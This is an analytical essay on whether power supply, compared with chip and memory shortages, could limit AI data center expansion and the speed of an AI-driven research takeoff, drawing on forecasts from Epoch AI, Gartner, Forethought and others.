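TechRadar's report that power could halt the AI boom by 2030 combines research by the insurance broker Howden with a forecast of chip supply. Howden found that the electricity demand of American data centers had grown by 19 percent a year since 2000, while the grid had grown by 2 percent. It estimated that up to 58 percent of data centers' power would have to come from alternative sources if they kept expanding at this rate without using more of the grid. New factories were expected to ease the chip shortage by late 2027 or early 2028, leaving power as the lasting problem.

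TechRadar's headline that demand "outpaces supply by 10x" compares growth rates, not amounts of power. Data centers used 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so their 19 percent growth adds demand equal to about 1 percent of the grid a year, while the grid grows by 2 percent. If both rates held until 2030, data centers would need an extra 7 percent of the 2025 grid, and the grid would have grown by 10 percent. Howden's growth rates alone therefore don't imply that construction will stop. A shortage would come from faster growth than in the past, from other users who need more power, or from data centers crowding into a few regions.

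Gartner, the research firm whose June report TechRadar cites for the 2030 date, expects faster growth. Gartner (2026) forecast that the world's data centers would use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 26 percent more than the year before, and over 1,200 by 2030. It said the grid would not supply enough power for future construction, but it did not say construction would halt. It advised companies to use power more efficiently and to secure grid access, which would make little sense if no more data centers could open.

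### Which shortage comes when

Forecasts of demand differ even more than forecasts of supply. If American additions grow at a steady rate from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues' figures suggest, they total about 236 gigawatts. The International Energy Agency expects only 120 gigawatts of new data centers worldwide by 2030, three-quarters of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. If 70 percent of the AI capacity is American, that is about 63 gigawatts, which the supply in Epoch AI's tally could probably cover, though it could not cover 236. However, the agency's figure is for data centers it expects companies to finish, so the power shortage may already have lowered it.

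The evidence suggests that chips are the main limit on the industry as a whole in 2026 and 2027. The price of memory tripled, while a buyer who wanted a turbine years early paid 16 to 46 percent extra. Developers would have had little reason to pay triple the old price for memory if they had expected many finished chips to sit idle for lack of power. Comparing these prices understates the power shortage, though, because nobody can bid for an earlier grid connection, and some regions were clearly short of power already.

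The main constraint probably shifts from memory to power in 2028. New memory factories should be opening then, while S&P Global expects the American power crunch to be at its worst through 2028 and 2029. Most of the gas plants that PJM chose for faster approval won't open before 2029, and Texas's efforts to speed up gas plants will have little effect before then either. A separate analysis, S&P Global (2026), found that the larger obstacle was a lack of transmission lines and substations, which more turbines at a distant power plant would not fix.

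Higher electricity prices might lead to new power plants, but other customers would have to pay those prices too. Wood Mackenzie's *Breaking the speed limit* (2026) estimates that wholesale power in Texas sells for $30 to $40 per megawatt-hour and that investors need a price of $78 to $100 to build new gas plants. Closing that gap would raise prices by about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and add less than 5 percent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site. Households would pay the same increase without the revenue from AI, and Wood Mackenzie expects a political outcry if prices rise that far. It also expects that many of the on-site projects in American connection queues, which total more than 90 gigawatts, will never be built.

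If power becomes the limit, memory could get cheaper, because cloud companies that can't open new sites buy fewer chips and chipmakers then need less memory. TrendForce's forecast of lower prices in 2028 rests partly on weaker demand. Tom's Hardware cites the defeat of data center measures in November's American elections as a reason to doubt that North American buyers will keep making up for falling orders elsewhere. A fall in memory prices in 2028 could therefore mean either that there is enough AI computing or that there are too few sites with the power to run it.

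## AI research that speeds up faster than power plants are built

Forecasts of chip and power shortages assume that demand for computing keeps growing over several years. A takeoff could raise that demand within months, but it might also need fewer new chips than an ordinary buildout, because AI can improve without new hardware. The importance of power therefore depends on what drives the takeoff.

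### Three feedback loops and the power each one needs

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems find better training methods, data and ways to use finished models, and the improved models then do more of this research. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia and ASML, so that the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more chip factories.

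| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth | New power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 factors of ten | None |
| Chip technology | Many months to print the new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten | None, if new chips replace old ones watt for watt |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 5 factors of ten | In proportion to the number of chips |

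The last column is an inference from how each loop works. The other figures come from Davidson and colleagues, who call them very rough. A loop accelerates if doubling the effort put into it more than doubles its output, because each round then takes less time than the one before. For software, their central estimate is that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the chance of acceleration at only about half.

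Better software needs no extra electricity. If a developer finds a method that trains the same model with a tenth of the computing, it benefits as much as it would from having ten times as many chips, and its power bill stays the same.

Replacing old racks with better ones that draw the same power also requires no extra electricity. Davidson and colleagues estimate that producing as many chips as the world already has would take about a year. An owner who keeps the old chips running as well needs power for both.

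Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 takes 30 gigawatts, which Epoch AI notes is close to New York State's peak demand. Ten times as many similar chips would need another 270 gigawatts, more than the total capacity of the gas turbines that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy plan to make for the whole world from 2026 to 2030.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first and chip production last, so the loop that needs the most power would start last. They estimate an 80 percent chance that chip production would eventually accelerate, but this leaves out regulation and other human obstacles. Permits and local opposition are among the main causes of delay for power plants, so the estimate is little help in predicting when that would happen.

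In one future they find plausible, software improves a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows down, and further progress has to come from better and more numerous chips. Power would hardly affect the burst, but it could determine the pace of the takeoff afterwards.

### Ten times the research computing within a year

Suppose a developer has 3 gigawatts of computing equipment connected and uses a third of it for research. When a takeoff begins, the developer wants to increase its research computing tenfold within a year, from 1 gigawatt to 10. The 3-gigawatt starting point is realistic because OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.4, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and outside forecasters expected each to reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

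The quickest way for a developer to get more computing for research is to stop serving customers. Research then gets all 3 gigawatts, up from 1. The 2 gigawatts that had served customers would rent for $20 to $26 billion a year, at $10 to $13 billion per gigawatt, and some of the customers won't come back.

A developer gains less from moving its customers' computing to research if research already uses a larger share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and customers, so the move could only have doubled its research computing. Dylan Patel estimated that AI companies in general use 60 percent for research, and at that share the move would multiply research computing by 1.7.

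The developer in the example could look for the 7 gigawatts it still lacks in data centers that other companies already run. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* concludes that OpenAI's gigawatts most likely count only computing equipment, while the worldwide 30 gigawatts include cooling and losses. Without cooling and losses, the worldwide total is about 21 gigawatts, so the developer would need a third of all the AI computing that existed at the end of 2025.

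The total has grown since then, though estimates differ on how much. Epoch AI expected the world's AI computing to roughly triple in 2026. OpenAI's power use has tripled each year while its computing has quadrupled, because newer chips do more work per watt. At the same ratio of power growth to computing growth, the world would have about 48 gigawatts of AI computing equipment at the end of 2026. *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Gartner expects AI servers to use 31 percent of all data center electricity in 2026, and 258 terawatt-hours in 2027. If the servers run at 71 percent of their maximum on average, as in Epoch AI's cost model, Gartner's forecasts suggest a lower total of about 35 gigawatts at the turn of the year. So 7 gigawatts would be a seventh to a fifth of the total.

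Much of that computing could in principle be rented. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies and to uses such as image generation and choosing what people see on social media. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis data center, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The first site has roughly a third of a gigawatt of computing by OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, so the developer in the example would need about twenty more like it.

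At the usual $10 to $15 million per megawatt, 7 gigawatts would cost $70 to $105 billion a year. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. The developer would have to raise this money just after turning its customers away. Buyers of this size also push up the price. Rents for AI chips had already risen about 30 percent by May 2026, which Epoch AI attributed largely to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. If two rivals tried the same thing at once, the three companies would need 21 gigawatts, or about half of all AI computing capacity.

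Outbidding other users of electricity would do little within a year. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, 2025) describes how data center companies spent two decades taking over the power equipment of closed steel mills and car factories. A developer could also pay a working factory to shut down and hand over its electricity. But the developer would still have to put up a building, install cooling and wire the racks. PJM estimates that this takes 12 to 18 months for a gigawatt site, while Patel and Dean estimate about two years.

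Even the quicker gas turbines, ordered on the first day of the takeoff, would arrive at least six months too late.

### What is already under construction

The example so far leaves out everything the developer had ordered before the takeoff began. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double digits" of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, as Epoch AI assumes, and the company has about 5.5 at the end of 2026, a developer on the same path would go from a little over 3 gigawatts in mid-2026 to about 8 in mid-2027. The newer chips would also do more work per watt, so the developer's computing power would grow about 3.5-fold.

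If the developer gave all its computing to research, it would have about ten times the research computing it started with, without outbidding anyone or building another power plant.

This changes the answer for a company that was already growing very fast, but only because people had decided on the new sites one to two years earlier, expecting ordinary growth, and only if those sites open on time. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists OpenAI's Stargate project as having 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, out of more than 9 due by 2029.

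Replacing old chips would help too. Suppose that half of the original 3 gigawatts runs chips that do a third as much work per watt as the latest ones. Replacing them would let the developer do 50% more work with the same power connection. The obstacles would be the price of the new chips, $60 to $75 billion at the prices Dylan Patel quoted, and getting them while memory is short.

### Months, a few years or a decade

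According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson estimated in March 2025 that a takeoff would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one year, and might fit ten. A rough calculation shows how large a contribution power could make to the three-year case.

In recent years OpenAI's computing has grown about fourfold a year, and the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. At those rates, over three years computing grows 64-fold and software improves 27-fold, for a combined gain of about 1,700-fold. To make that gain in one year, software would have to improve about 430-fold if computing grew at its usual fourfold rate, or about 170-fold if computing grew tenfold. Even with an extraordinary rush for power, most of the gain would have to come from better software, so a one-year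 takeoff can't happen unless the software loop is very strong.

Longer takeoffs leave time to build new power supplies. The table shows how long each kind would be in use before the takeoff ended if a developer ordered it on the first day.

| Ordered on the first day | Wait | Six-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gas turbines | 18–24 months | Never | Last 12–18 months | 8 years or more |
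| New gigawatt data center | About 2 years | Never | Last year | 8 years |
| New memory factory | About 2 years | Never | Last year | 8 years |
| New gas plant on PJM's grid | 44 months | Never | Never | 6 years |

In a takeoff of a few months, nobody can add many chips or much power. The developer with the most equipment already running has the advantage, and the price of electricity hardly matters.

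Power is most likely to slow a takeoff that lasts one to three years. That is long enough for a developer to use up the spare capacity in other companies' data centers, but too short to build most new power plants. On-site generators would make the biggest difference here, since a developer who ordered turbines at the start of a three-year takeoff could run them for a year or more. If software improves quickly at first and then slows down, extra computing would help most in the last year, when the turbines would be running.

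The supply of computing that leading AI developers could rent from other companies may shrink before a takeoff begins. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together hold a fifth of the world's AI computing and grow a third faster than the rest of the industry. They would hold two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. If a takeoff began then, they would have few other companies to rent from, and computing for research could grow only as fast as the industry could build more.

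Over a decade, money can do much more to expand turbine production. Patel and Dean calculated that the largest manufacturers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from selling roughly 100 gigawatts of gas turbines. If AI companies paid twice that, the extra $100 billion would cover those manufacturers' capital spending for 20 years at current rates. The manufacturers have good reason to hesitate, since they nearly went bankrupt after expanding for a boom in the early 2000s, but a large enough advance payment would remove that risk. AI companies could afford this because power is a small part of what they spend on a data center.

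AI would still need enormous amounts of power. In Patel and Dean's scenario of explosive growth, the leading company is adding a gigawatt a week by 2036, and AI worldwide draws twice as much power as America now generates. They thought labor might be the worst shortage. The 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene had more than 5,000 workers. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers, and America has 800,000 electricians. Higher pay can attract workers from other industries over several years, but a takeoff of a few months would be too short for that.

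### Does research slow down when computing stops growing?

All of this assumes that a fixed amount of computing limits research. It might not, if AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments by reasoning better. Developers test ideas by training models, and it is hard to tell in advance which ideas will work. But a more careful researcher can design smaller tests, stop failing ones early and avoid testing bad ideas.

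The CES formula from the German gas debate can express this disagreement, with computing and thinking as the two inputs. If each has a weight of one half and AI does 100 times as much thinking as today's researchers, research runs at the following multiples of today's speed.

| Elasticity of substitution | No extra computing | Three times the computing | Ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
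| 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.71 | 4 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 13 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 17 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 35 | 39 | 46 |

If the elasticity is 0.71, ten times as much computing makes research six times faster than it would otherwise be, so a developer short of power has a serious problem. If it is 2.58, the same increase in computing makes research less than a third faster.

The elasticity of 0.71 is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that Epoch AI used to argue that software alone could not sustain a takeoff. At 0.71, research could never run more than about six times as fast as today without extra computing, however much thinking AI did. The 2.58 figure comes from Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which has the only direct estimate for AI companies. It uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between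 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and companies responded by using far more computing per employee, which suggests that one can replace the other to some extent. The estimate was 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to salaries, even though computing got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of –0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. If the elasticity is zero, no amount of thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity below 1, software alone could produce explosive growth only if new ideas got easier to find quickly enough for human researchers to set it off by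 themselves, which they think implausible.

The two results can't both be right, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year. The version with experiments therefore uses training computing to explain a quantity they calculated from training computing, and they warn that its estimate could be "badly wrong". The assumed ratio is also doubtful, because Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's computing for research and training in 2024 went to experiments and only a small part to the final training runs.

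Davidson answered the objection about computing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He pointed out that the estimates from manufacturing are based on changes of about two times in the ratio of workers to machines, while a takeoff would change the ratio of thinking to computing by several factors of ten. The estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, rather than smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the company's best one instead of its typical one. The median answer was six times.

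Davidson's most important argument is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and those need more computing as the models grow. Davidson answered that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of computing, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

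This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff on fixed hardware, because total computing grew quickly throughout those ten years. Developers may have needed that growth even if they did not need more of the largest experiments.

Evidence also suggests that better algorithms depend on having more computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms improved by about 2.5 times a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would help only while the developer kept adding computing, so progress on a fixed number of chips would stop. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation: researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because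 they expected computing to keep growing. If so, they might find other methods once it stopped growing, but nobody has tried this at a leading company.

Newer work hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor replaces human labor in research but leaves the limits that experiments impose to future work.

Davidson, the best-known critic of the bottleneck argument, thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing makes little difference until AI does many thousands of times as much thinking as human researchers do now. He still puts the chance of a very large software takeoff, a 100,000-fold gain within a year on existing hardware, at only 10 to 40 percent.

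### How strong the loops are now

A takeoff that doesn't depend on new computing has to feed itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, and they worked out how strong the software loop would have to be. The condition multiplies three numbers:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of AI ability) × (extra ability per unit of software efficiency) > 1

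They set the return to research at 1, because each year algorithms have become about three times as efficient while the number of researchers and chips has also roughly tripled. They measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and put the third number at about 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research output by at least 15 percent.

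The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, they would have needed a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to rise as models get better.

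The threshold assumes that research would respond as strongly as it did while computing was growing. If half of past algorithmic progress depended on that growth, the return to research without it would be 0.5, and each point would have to raise output by about 30 percent. A power shortage would therefore weaken the software loop even though the loop itself uses no new power.

AI systems that do research also run on the same chips as their experiments, so if the number of chips is fixed, running more of these systems leaves less computing for experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

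Cunningham and colleagues describe another route, in which better AI earns more money, which buys more computing. This could keep a takeoff going even if software alone could not, but new data centers would have to wait for power and permits. They note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Whether power is a brake

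The strongest case that power would slow a takeoff starts from the observation that nobody has seen AI improve quickly for long without more computing, and evidence on large models suggests that the two depend on each other. In a takeoff, every leading developer would want more computing at once, so renting from others would only redistribute the existing supply. New power would take years, and by then chips may be easier to get than power. From about 2028, when memory should be less scarce, a developer could have racks ready for every gigawatt it managed to connect, so each month of delay in connecting power would directly slow research.

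The strongest counterargument is that a takeoff could be very fast without ten times the computing. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and one million can train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at once. A developer can triple its research computing by turning away customers, and sites already under construction will add more. Even at an elasticity of 0.71, three times the computing and a hundred times the thinking would make research about ten times as fast.

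The second case seems stronger for the first year of a takeoff, and the first case for what follows. Ten times today's speed would be a takeoff by any definition, and limited power could not prevent it if AI could do a hundred times as much useful research. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a developer whose computing has stopped growing would eventually slow down again. How quickly it could connect new sites would then matter a great deal.

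That makes the timing of power purchases more important than the price. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. A developer that expects a takeoff in 2028 has to commit to its sites in 2026, before it can know whether one will come. Even at double the price, electricity is a small part of what the developer risks, since an unneeded site would leave it with tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.
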